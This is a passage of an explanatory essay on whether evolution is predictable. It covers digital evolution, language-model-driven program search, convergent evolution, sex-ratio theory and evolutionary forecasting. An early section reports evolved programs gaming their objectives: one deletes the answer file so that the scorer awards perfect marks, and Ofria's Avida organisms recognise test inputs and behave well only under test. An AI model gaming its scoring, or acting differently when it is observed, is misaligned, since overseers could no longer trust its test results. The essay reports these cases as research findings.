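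Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida in 2003 to study how complex functions evolve. They rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest compares two strings of ones and zeros and reports, position by position, whether they match. They ran evolution 50 times from the same simple ancestor, which could copy itself but perform none of the operations. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When the researchers removed the rewards for the eight easier operations and ran another 50 populations, it evolved in none of them.

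The successful populations evolved the operation by different routes, and no particular simpler operation was necessary. Some of the important mutations were harmful when they first appeared. A forecaster who knew everything about the rewards and the ancestor, and had seen all 50 runs, could have done little better than a coin toss at predicting whether the next run would succeed. She could have been confident of the broader claim that the operation would be very unlikely to evolve without rewards for simpler ones.

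Other programmers have found that evolution meets their objective in ways they never intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which Joel Lehman and colleagues compiled from researchers' own accounts, contains many such cases:

- A system evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each repaired program by how closely its output matched the correct answers in a file. One program deleted the file. The scoring code then found nothing to compare and gave perfect marks.
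- Researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. They assumed that it would need some contact, but one evolved version turned onto its back and crawled on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground.
- In a contest to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one program won by choosing squares an enormous distance away. Its opponents tried to represent such a large board, ran out of memory and crashed.
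- Ofria wanted to stop Avida programs from evolving faster copying, so he tested each mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to respond to the inputs that marked the test and stopped copying themselves there, but copied quickly everywhere else.

In each case the product satisfied the objective the programmer wrote, which differed from the one the programmer intended. Someone who read the scoring code closely might have noticed that a missing file would earn full marks, but it was hard to think of that possibility beforehand among all the things a program can do. Ofria's case is different because the programs behaved well under test and badly elsewhere, so even their test results did not reliably predict their behaviour.

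Like the ice cream example, these stories can't show how common surprises are. Published papers also undercount surprises because, according to the collection, researchers usually fix the bug or change the experiment instead of reporting what happened. The collection also includes digital organisms that closely resembled natural ones, a result an informed observer might have expected.

### Language models that propose the variants

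Mutations in bacteria are no more likely to occur because they would help. In some recent systems, by contrast, a large language model rewrites a program in ways that might improve it, and an automatic test decides which versions to keep. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has found better methods for scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication this way. Its users can specify exactly what counts as a better method, but they run the search because they don't know what it will look like.

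In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small OpenAI model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a virtual computer's memory, and each is meant to make the others crash. The surviving warriors divide a fixed reward equally at each step of a battle, so a warrior scores best if it survives for a long time and its opponents crash early.

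In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 96.3 per cent of these opponents. But the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them, so selection for beating one opponent had mostly produced specialists.

The second experiment consisted of 96 runs of evolution, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the new warrior had to beat the winners of the earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against 317 human-written opponents that were not used in training. Their patterns of results against these opponents also became more alike across the runs, although their code did not. Similarly, the heat-adapted bacteria were more alike in which parts of the cell changed than in their exact mutations.

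The convergence is weak and appears only when the researchers combine many runs, and the trend suggests that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Kumar and colleagues describe each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the 317 opponents, so two warriors with quite different tactics would count as similar if they beat the same opponents. All 96 runs also used the same language model with the same instructions, which may have led them towards similar strategies. However, the runs started from different programs, so their convergence is stronger evidence against dependence on history than if they had all started from the same one.

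How the researchers chose the opponents also affected the results. When each new warrior faced only the previous winner, the runs often produced rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors. When each new warrior faced as many as ten earlier winners, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles. A forecaster who knew only that the objective was to win could not have told whether to expect many cycles or few.

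### From repeated runs to forecasts

Repeated runs show how often one starting point leads to the same result. They help someone to forecast the next run, but less than we might expect when there are only a few of them. Suppose that a trait has evolved in all twelve of Lenski's populations, and let *p* be the probability that it evolves in any one of them. Twelve successes in a row would have a probability of at least 5 per cent as long as

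p¹² ≥ 0.05, which means p ≥ 0.78

The evidence is therefore compatible with the trait failing to appear in about a fifth of future runs.

All twelve populations evolved larger cells, so a thirteenth population from the same ancestor would probably do so too. This would be much harder to predict without having seen any of the runs. Even someone who knew both the objective (leaving more descendants) and the environment (a flask of glucose) might just as reasonably have expected smaller cells, since each would need less food.

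Populations with the same ancestor may also evolve alike more because of that ancestor than because of selection. Blount describes a 2002 experiment by Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell in which digital organisms with no evolutionary past reached many different well-adapted forms, even in a very simple environment. Organisms that had already evolved for some time were limited to fewer outcomes. Blount argues that a shared history may rule out the alternatives, and that repetition is good evidence for the power of selection only if the repeated outcome is the fittest one available. Lenski's twelve populations descend from an ordinary bacterium with billions of years of evolution behind it, so they can't show what would have happened from a very different starting point.

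A forecaster can sometimes use earlier runs to avoid part of the work of a new one. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a warrior's code alone, what share of the 317 human-written opponents the warrior would defeat or tie with. Calculating this directly takes 317 battles of up to 80,000 steps each, and a tiny change in the code can reverse the result of a battle. The model still accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in this share among warriors it had not seen, but only because it was trained on results from many warriors the researchers had already simulated.

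## Repeated and unique traits in the history of life

Laboratory replays last for decades at most, and most of them use microbes. To test whether evolution repeats itself over millions of years, biologists compare lineages that faced similar conditions in nature. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) treats such lineages as natural replays. Nobody controlled their environments. They also started from different ancestors, so they resemble Travisano's maltose experiment more than Lenski's twelve flasks.

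### Conway Morris's reply to Gould

Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, even if the tape of life were replayed a million times. His best-known opponent is the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who helped describe the Burgess Shale fossils and whose work Gould praised in *Wonderful Life*. Conway Morris came to believe that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited" (*Life's Solution*, 2003, quoted by Blount and colleagues). His main evidence is convergence. The usual explanation for convergence, given by the palaeontologist George McGhee, is that physics and geometry leave only a few ways to solve a functional problem.

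A critic could reply that each case of convergence depends on earlier luck. Birds evolved from theropods, the mostly two-legged dinosaurs that include *Velociraptor*, so without theropods there might have been no birds. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, answers that the earlier steps were convergent too. He thinks flight evolved at least twice among theropods, and possibly four times. He also points to *Effigia*, a reptile from a different group that looked so much like a theropod that palaeontologists had mistaken a close relative of it for a dinosaur. If several lineages could have taken each step, the outcome doesn't depend on any one of them surviving.

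This is a good answer for any single step, but a long series of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If an outcome needs ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening in time, its probability is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Conway Morris also denies that Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria support Gould. He accepts that luck played a part in their evolution. But most other microbes can feed on citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes can too, thanks to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He therefore calls the contingency genuine "but of only parochial relevance". He and Lenski's team are making different predictions. A forecaster could safely predict that some microbes will eat citrate where it is plentiful, but not which of twelve flasks will produce them. The plasmids are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because many strains may have acquired the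 ability from a few original sources.

### Eyes and wings

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) evolved camera eyes separately. In both, a single lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer, the retina. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, they leave from the back of the retina, so it has no blind spot. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, while the octopus's develops from its outer skin, and the two use different types of light-sensitive cell. Humans focus by changing the shape of the lens, while an octopus focuses by moving it.

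Someone who understood optics could have predicted the lens and the retina, but would have had no reason to predict the blind spot. Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes also did not evolve completely independently. The last common ancestor of the two groups lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only very simple eyes, but both lineages inherited from it light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development.

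Powered flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. A bat's wing is a membrane stretched between several long fingers, a pterosaur's was a membrane supported by one very long finger, and a bird's consists mostly of feathers. Insects have wings in addition to their six legs. Blount and colleagues accept that it is partly arbitrary whether we count these wings as one outcome or several. The three vertebrate groups also started from similar anatomy, since each had inherited a forelimb with the same basic bones.

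### The anole lizards of the Caribbean

Eyes and wings are single features, but whole sets of species have also evolved alike. The best-known example is the *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, the four large islands of the Greater Antilles. Biologists including Jonathan Losos have sorted most of these lizards into six body types, named after where the lizards usually live.

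| Body type | Typical build | Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-giant | Very large | All four |
| Trunk-crown | Large toe pads, often green | All four |
| Twig | Slender, with short legs | All four |
| Trunk-ground | Stocky, with long legs | All four |
| Grass-bush | Slender, with a very long tail | Cuba, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico |
| Trunk | Flattened | Cuba, Hispaniola |

The types mostly evolved separately on each island. Jamaica's twig anole, for example, is more closely related to Jamaica's other anoles than to Cuba's twig anoles. Four islands and six types make 24 possible combinations, and 21 of them exist.

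The pattern has exceptions. Cuba has some large, slow anoles that eat snails and have no counterpart on the other islands. Many anoles in Central and South America don't fit any of the six types, although they also live on trunks, twigs and bushes. Biologists also defined the types after seeing the lizards, so 21 out of 24 doesn't measure the accuracy of a prediction.

All these lizards inherited a similar body, including toe pads that grip smooth surfaces. Their similarity across islands therefore suggests that chance matters little once a population has that starting point. It provides much less evidence about causal dependence, the other idea that Beatty found in Gould, because no island started with a very different animal.

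### Places where evolution took another direction

New Zealand is closer to such a test, since it has no native land mammals except bats. Blount and colleagues cite it as evidence against the idea that life on an Earth-like planet would look much like life here. New Zealand's animals included moas (huge flightless birds), kiwis, flightless wrens, a flightless parrot, giant eagles and giant snails, and one of its bats often hunts on the ground. Someone who predicted animals like deer and mice would have been wrong about their bodies, but might have been right about some of their ways of life, since moas browsed on plants as deer do.

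The same role can produce different bodies even where mammals are present. Woodpeckers hammer into dead wood with their beaks and pull out grubs with a long tongue. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws into the wood and pulls the grubs out with a long, thin finger. Each lineage adapted the parts it already had, since birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beak.

Some animals and plants have no close counterpart. Blount and colleagues list elephants, chameleons, octopuses, the platypus and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with only two leaves. An article in Nautilus considers the possible explanation that such species live in unique environments. That seems unlikely for the platypus, which hunts small animals in streams, because other continents have streams full of small animals too.

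### Vermeij's count of unique and repeated innovations

Both sides can list many examples, so the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tried to compare them. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) examined 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique and 55 that had evolved more than once. According to Live Science, the first group included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, and the second included eyes, ears, venom injection and multicellular bodies.

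Most of the supposedly unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. Vermeij argued that an old innovation can look unique because other lineages that had it died out without leaving fossils. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that he supported this by looking at groups of species that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some sea snails use in hunting. Of the groups with a fossil record, between half and three-quarters had five species or fewer, and such small groups can easily disappear without trace.

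An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an innovation evolved *k* times and that each lineage has a probability *s* of leaving living descendants. If we can see the innovation today, the probability that only one lineage still has it is

ks(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

If an innovation evolved five times and each lineage had a 20 per cent chance of survival, the chance that only one lineage survived, given that at least one did, would be about 61 per cent, so the innovation would probably look unique. If each lineage had a 90 per cent chance of survival, as it might for a recent innovation, the figure would be less than 0.1 per cent.

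Complex cells, which have a nucleus and usually contain mitochondria that supply their energy, may be a case of this kind. All known complex cells, including those of animals, plants and fungi, seem to descend from a single merger between two simpler microbes. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from more than half a billion years ago could come from separate mergers that left no living descendants. As support, they cite the photosynthesis of plants and algae, which originated when an ancient cell took in a bacterium. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we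 would probably not know that photosynthesis had been acquired this way more than once.

Once a trait has evolved, it can also prevent later alternatives from succeeding. Vermeij's example, given in UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, is the genetic code, which early organisms shared by swapping genes, so a different code that arose later could not have spread. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes a similar argument about microbes that live on light. They evolved two systems for capturing it, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a relative of vitamin A. As Mills and colleagues describe the argument, one system makes better use of scarce light and the other of scarce protein, and together they prevent a third from becoming established. A trait might therefore be easy to evolve and still appear only once or twice.

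These arguments weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "it was unlikely". But they don't show that any particular trait was likely, because we don't know how many lineages are missing from the fossil record. The argument from age also doesn't cover everything on Vermeij's list. Feathers and turtle shells evolved among reptiles, well within the last half a billion years, and language is younger still. Vermeij nevertheless concluded that a replay of evolution would follow a similar course with different species, and he expected even language to evolve again in some form.

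### Repeatability among close and distant relatives

Although the lists conflict, Blount and colleagues found that populations of the same species, or of closely related species, evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do. They are also more likely to use the same genes. *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* likewise reports that the longer lineages have been apart, the fewer of the genes involved in repeated adaptation they share.

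In *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Ord and Summers (2015) measured the trend by collecting ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. If relatedness made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives, because there are more pairs of them. For example, a family with ten genera of ten species each has 450 pairs of species within a genus and 4,500 pairs from different genera. But the number of reports fell as evolutionary distance grew. Ord and Summers therefore thought Gould was "generally right" about long periods.

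Reports of repeated evolution fell steeply among more distant relatives for body form, and less steeply for behaviour and physiology. When animals had evolved different forms that did the same job, as the woodpecker and the aye-aye did, reports were common among both distant and close relatives. So a forecaster who has seen only a distant relative would do better to predict what a trait will do than what it will look like. However, biologists may look for repetition more often among close relatives, which would exaggerate the trend.

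*Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* (Berger, Stoilova and colleagues, 2026) reports that distantly related species of jellyfish and their relatives had often acquired identical genetic changes through natural selection, even when their lineages had split more than 600 million years ago. Most of these changes were not linked to any obvious trait that had evolved repeatedly.

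A survey of more than 99 per cent of bird species gives more support to Conway Morris. Nine body measurements were enough to identify a bird's diet and way of feeding with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy. Cosmos' *Vast avian database links form to function* gives the examples of penguins, which resemble the auks of the northern hemisphere, and toucans, which resemble the hornbills of Africa and Asia. One of the researchers, Alex Pigot, took the findings to mean that evolution is predictable. But a forecaster has to predict a body from a way of life, and the survey did the reverse. All birds also inherited wings and a beak, so the survey can't show what would have filled their roles if birds had never evolved. New Zealand offers that kind of evidence about mammals, because other animals took their roles there.

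### Counting the opportunities

Blount and colleagues use sabre teeth to show why we need to count the lineages that could have evolved a trait but didn't, as well as those that did. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores (the order that includes cats and dogs) and once each in two other groups of mammals. Five successes would be a rate of 83 per cent if six lineages had the opportunity, but only 5 per cent if a hundred did, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the true rate.

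It isn't clear what counts as an opportunity to evolve a trait. Flying squirrels, colugos and some lizards glide between trees, and none of them has evolved powered flight. We could count each group as a failure to evolve it, but perhaps gliding suits them better, or birds and bats already occupy the roles they would have taken. The count also depends on when we look, since a lineage that hasn't evolved a trait might still do so.

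One way to make progress is to study what never evolved. Vermeij (2015), in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, examined 32 states that complex organisms seem unable to reach, and argued that none of the constraints on them is absolute. If he is right, a form that has never evolved may still do so later, which makes failures even harder to count.

### Which features of minds might evolve again

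Only a species with language and technology can ask how likely they were to evolve. Any such species will find at least one example, itself, however rare such species are, so our own existence tells us little about the odds.

Mills and colleagues suspect that many of the abilities behind human technology have evolved repeatedly. They point out that crows and octopuses use tools, and that wolves and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. They also suggest that humans may have kept a second technological species from evolving by taking over the role, although biologists still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction. None of this shows that language has evolved repeatedly. A forecaster who knew about crows and octopuses might have expected more clever animals to evolve, but would have had much less reason to expect grammar.

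The philosopher Russell Powell makes a similar distinction in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He argues that similarities caused by inherited development don't count against Gould, because they show the influence of history. He therefore gives more weight to cases like vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders). Some animals in each group evolved senses that form an image of their surroundings and brains that use it to recognise objects and guide action. Powell thinks that minds of this kind may well evolve again wherever there are complex, active animals. He is much more doubtful that the human ability to build up technology and culture over generations would evolve again.

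Three origins is a small sample, and all three groups inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor. Powell's argument is also about what minds can do, and animals with similar abilities can have very different preferences. An octopus and a crow can both solve puzzles to get food, but most octopuses live alone, while many crows live in families and help raise their younger siblings.

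## Evolutionary predictions made before the facts were known

Biologists recognised repeated traits such as eyes and wings in hindsight, but a few biologists have described or calculated a trait before anyone had observed it. Their successes are the strongest biological evidence against the claim that the products of selection are broadly unpredictable. The cases differ in how much the predictor already knew and in whether the answer was still unknown.

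### How many sons a mother should have

Most species with separate sexes produce about as many males as females. This would be odd if selection favoured whatever made a population grow fastest, since one male can often fertilise many females. Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation, which was not entirely his own, starts from the fact that every offspring has one mother and one father, so the males in a generation have as many offspring in total as the females.

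Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and they produce 200 offspring. The average male has 200/20 = 10 offspring and the average female has 200/80 = 2.5, so a parent gets four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Genes for producing sons spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, genes for producing daughters spread instead, so the sex ratio is stable only when the numbers are equal. If one sex takes more resources to raise, parents should devote equal total resources to each sex, so if a son takes twice as much as a daughter, sons should be half as common as daughters.

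Fisher's argument explained a known sex ratio, but it also implies that a population pushed away from equality should evolve back towards it. David Conover and David Van Voorhees tested this in Atlantic silversides, fish whose sex depends partly on temperature, and published the result in 1990. They kept populations in conditions that at first produced far more of one sex than the other. Over the following generations, the rarer sex became more common until the numbers were about equal.

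Fisher's argument assumes that sons compete for mates with unrelated males. In 1967 William Hamilton worked out what should happen when brothers compete with each other, a situation he called local mate competition. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes a wasp that fits his assumptions well. The mother lays her eggs on a fly pupa, sometimes more than 50 at a single pupa. Her sons can't fly, so they stay where they emerged and compete for the females there. Her daughters typically mate once and then fly off to find new hosts.

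Suppose that *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on the same patch. All but one of them produce a share *s* of sons, and the remaining mother produces a share *x*. Her success is

W = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of the matings by the number of females on the patch. The share *s* is stable if no mother can do better by choosing a different one, so the slope of W must be zero when *x* equals *s*:

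(n − 1)(1 − s) / ns − 1/n − 1 = 0, which gives s = (n − 1) / 2n

For example, if two mothers share a patch and half of each one's offspring are sons, each mother scores 1. If one switches to a quarter sons, her score rises to about 1.17, because her sons lose few matings and she has more daughters for them to fertilise.

Hamilton's formula needs a further correction for wasps, whose unfertilised eggs become males and fertilised eggs become females. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains that inbreeding in such species makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. The corrected formula, (n − 1)(2n − 1) / n(4n − 1), predicts a slightly lower share of sons.

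| Mothers on the patch | Share of sons, simple rule | Share of sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As few as will fertilise the daughters | The same |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| Very many | Close to 50% | Close to 50% |

Hamilton already knew that some insects produced mostly daughters, but his theory also made a riskier prediction, that the share of sons should rise along a particular curve as more mothers laid eggs in the same patch. Later experiments on *Nasonia* found much the same pattern. Lone mothers usually produce 10 to 20 per cent sons, and the share rises towards a half as mothers are added. According to *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, organisms from malaria parasites to fig wasps adjust their sex ratios as the theory predicts.

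Hamilton also modelled fig wasps that have two kinds of male. Wingless males mate only inside the fig where they grew up, while winged males mate with females that left their figs unmated. If mothers lay one egg per fig, the share of males with wings should equal the share of females that grew up without a wingless male. *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios* reports that, in 114 figs from around Sydney, 84 per cent of males had wings (67 of 80) and 83 per cent of females had grown up without a wingless male (135 of 163).

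Some of the evidence for local mate competition is weaker, and the review of fig wasps calls some of the examples unconvincing. Mothers may also produce extra sons for reasons unrelated to competition. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues found that *Nasonia* mothers short of sperm have male-biased broods (*Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, 2022), as we would expect if they can't fertilise enough eggs.

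### Darwin's moth and Alexander's mole-rat

In 1862 Charles Darwin examined *Angraecum sesquipedale*, an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. When he probed the flower, the pollen came away only if he pushed right into its base. An insect would push that hard only if its tongue could barely reach the nectar. In his book on orchids that year, Darwin therefore predicted that Madagascar had moths with tongues 10 or 11 inches (25 to 28 centimetres) long.

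Some entomologists ridiculed the idea. Alfred Russel Wallace defended it in 1867 and expected the insect to be a hawkmoth, because he had measured an African hawkmoth with a tongue of seven and a half inches and a South American one with a tongue of more than nine. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a long-tongued Madagascan form of the same African moth and named it *praedicta*. Biologists did not confirm until the 1990s that it pollinates the orchid.

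Darwin published his prediction four decades before anyone described the moth, and he gave a length for its tongue that could have been wrong. He inferred that length from the flower, which had evolved together with its pollinator, rather than from the fact that selection favours reproduction.

Richard Alexander had less evidence to work from. He studied eusociality, a social system in which a queen reproduces while sterile workers help her. Biologists then knew of it only in insects. Gadagkar (2021) explains in *More Fun Than Fun* that Alexander thought other biologists put too much weight on relatedness. In 1974 he argued that eusociality evolves more easily where parents live with their offspring in protected nests and can manipulate them into becoming workers. Critics objected that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them should have become eusocial too. Alexander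 responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like.

Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, lists twelve features and the reasoning behind them. Alexander started from termites that nest inside logs. The nest had to be safe and expandable, with plenty of food that the animals could reach at little risk. Few logs could hold a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live entirely underground, which suggested a mammal, specifically a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, since scattered food such as grubs suits animals that feed alone. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but could be stopped by one or a few defenders. The animal would probably live in the open woodland or scrub of tropical Africa, because plants store water in large tubers where wet and dry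 seasons alternate, and hard clay keeps out digging predators.

Alexander described this animal in lectures at several American universities in 1975 and 1976. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that he had given a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat and suggested that he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the species. Nobody then knew how its colonies were organised. Jarvis reported in 1981 that they were eusocial.

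This is an impressive success, but it amounts to fewer than twelve correct predictions. Zoologists had known the naked mole-rat since the nineteenth century, so its burrows, diet and home in East Africa were already recorded, although Alexander reportedly knew nothing about them. Only its social system was newly discovered. The twelve features also depend on one another. For example, an animal that eats large tubers is likely to live where plants grow them. Braude wrote about twenty years after the lectures and cited no printed version of the list from that time, so it is hard to check exactly what Alexander said before Vaughan recognised the animal.

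Alexander's reasoning was also conditional. He described what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved, but didn't estimate how likely it was that one had. He didn't predict that the animal would be nearly hairless with protruding teeth.

### Dung flies and optimality models

Biologists often make numerical predictions with an optimality model. The modeller chooses a quantity that selection should maximise, lists the options open to the animal, measures how each option affects that quantity, and calculates which is best. Geoff Parker used this method in the 1970s to study how long yellow dung flies mate.

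Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay their eggs, and they usually carry sperm from earlier matings. A male who mates for longer displaces more of this sperm and fertilises more of the eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. He could spend that time looking for another female. If G(t) is the number of eggs he fertilises by mating for *t* minutes, and T is the time he needs to find one female and guard her while she lays, his rate of success is

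G(t) / (T + t)

This is highest when the gain from one more minute has fallen to the average rate. Some invented numbers show how the best time depends on T.

| Minutes of mating | Eggs fertilised | Eggs per minute if T = 150 | Eggs per minute if T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 75 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 84 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 86 | 0.43 | 1.08 |

The male should mate for about 40 minutes if females are hard to find, but only about 30 if they are easy to find. For real flies, Parker and his colleagues measured G by interrupting matings and T by watching flies in the field. Their prediction is usually given as 41 minutes, though *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives 42. Real matings last about 36 minutes on average.

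The calculated time is about 15 per cent too long, which is close for a model with so few parts. Biologists had already timed the matings, so the model didn't predict an unknown fact. The calculation still tests the theory, because it didn't use the observed 36 minutes and could have given five minutes or three hours.

The same approach explains differences between flies. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to obtain a female, so they should mate for longer, and they do. Simmons and colleagues also report that males mate for longer with larger females, who carry more eggs, and that the model predicts the size of this effect well. They say the dung fly may be the only species in which biologists have compared numerical predictions of how males allocate sperm with what males do.

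### Forecasts of influenza, stick insects and snails

*Wolbachia versus dengue* describes two ways to predict evolution. A forecaster can assume that what evolved in one place or period will evolve again, or work out which variants selection will favour. The second method can fail even if she understands selection perfectly, because the necessary genetic variation may be missing. Most of the recent forecasts use the first method or combine the two.

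Influenza forecasts are useful because manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine for the coming winter. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that estimated the fitness of each strain from its mutations. Mutations at the sites that human antibodies recognise could help the virus escape immunity, and the model treated mutations elsewhere as slightly harmful. According to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*, the model predicted about a year ahead which clades (groups of strains with a common ancestor) would grow, with 93 per cent accuracy, and which would decline, with 76 per cent accuracy.

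*Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* reports that a method with no specific knowledge of influenza did about as well. The method ranks strains by how their family tree branches, since a fit strain quickly produces many descendants. Using samples collected up to February, it picked a strain likely to be closely related to the viruses circulating in October.

In 2021, *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* showed that a method can pick a good representative of future viruses without being able to predict which mutations will take over. The best predictor of whether a mutation would spread through the whole population was how common it already was, as we would expect if it were neutral. The branching score added little to this prediction. It could still pick a good representative because it favoured typical strains, which future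 viruses resemble more than they resemble unusual ones.

More recent methods use more data. In *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues (2024) combine genetic sequences from around the world with case numbers, laboratory tests of how antibodies recognise each strain, and other properties of the virus. They forecast how common each clade will be up to a year ahead. Day's theorem does not rule out prediction over such short periods.

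*Timema cristinae*, a Californian stick insect, has one generation a year, and some of its green individuals have a white stripe that hides them on narrow leaves. In *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects* (2018), Nosil, Villoutreix and colleagues used the earlier years of an 18-year series of counts from one site to predict the later years, which they had withheld. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the stripe (r² = 0.86), but only 14% of the variation in whether the insects were green or dark (r² = 0.14). For the stripe, r² was still above 0.8 after a decade.

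The stripe was so predictable because its frequency went up one year and down the next. Birds probably learn to look for whichever form is common, which gives the rare form an advantage. To test this, Nosil and colleagues released 1,000 insects on bushes where the stripe is good camouflage. The proportion of striped insects rose in all ten groups that started with 20 per cent striped, but showed no consistent change in those that started with 80 per cent. Body colour, by contrast, depends on temperature, camouflage, fungal infection and mating success, which can favour different colours.

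Low scores may be more typical. The same method gave values of 0.03 to 0.18 for Darwin's finches and two species of moth over periods of 3 to 10 years. Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, argue that missing data, as well as chance, may cause such failures. For example, biologists know that drought affects the finches' beaks by changing which seeds are available, but they can't forecast droughts years ahead.

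The stripe result has also held up in other populations. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, found the same rises and falls in all ten populations they studied, using data collected over 30 years. These populations are usually several kilometres apart, and the insects move only about 12 metres in a generation, so each population evolves almost independently.

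The third forecast concerns snails on a tiny, wave-swept Swedish islet, where a bloom of toxic algae killed the whole population in 1988. In 1992, Kerstin Johannesson moved about 700 snails of the same species there from a sheltered shore with many crabs. Snails on crab-rich shores are large and have thick shells, while those on wave-swept rocks are small and have thin shells with wide openings. In *Predicting rapid adaptation in time from adaptation in space*, Garcia Castillo, Barton and colleagues (2024) predicted that the transplanted population would come to resemble snails on neighbouring wave-swept rocks, and followed it until 2021.

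The shells changed as predicted, mostly within about ten years, although part of the change was a direct response of growing snails to their new surroundings. Garcia Castillo and colleagues also predicted how much each genetic difference between the two kinds of snail would change on the islet, based on how strongly it separated them on other shores. The predictions accounted for 93 per cent of the variation among inversions, which are long stretches of chromosome that have flipped round, and 35 per cent among differences in single DNA letters. Some of the single-letter differences showed clear signs of selection, but the researchers couldn't predict which ones would.

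### Failed predictions and adjusted models

A list of successes proves little if biologists forget the failures. Suppose that ten modellers each have a 20 per cent chance of matching the facts by luck. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If only the successful one appears in textbooks, readers will think the method is much better than it is.

Biologists can also adjust a model until it fits. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, adaptationists looked for another. Research on sex ratios offers possible examples. Some wasps produce even fewer sons than Hamilton's theory predicts, and *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) showed that the theory could accommodate them if related females cooperate. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress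 number and kinship* (Gardner and Hardy, 2020) worked out how mothers should respond to sharing a patch with sisters, after experiments had found that some wasps do respond. In the dung fly, matings away from dung should be shorter than usual if males meet unmated females equally often in both places, but probably longer if some males specialise in searching elsewhere. An experiment found that they were 10 per cent longer, but biologists could have explained either result.

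Parker and the biologist John Maynard Smith replied that critics had misunderstood what the models are for. A modeller assumes that selection has maximised something and uses the model to test her ideas about the constraints on the animal, not to prove that animals are optimal. If the prediction fails, she has learned that she misunderstood the animal's options, what it loses by choosing each one, or the quantity being maximised.

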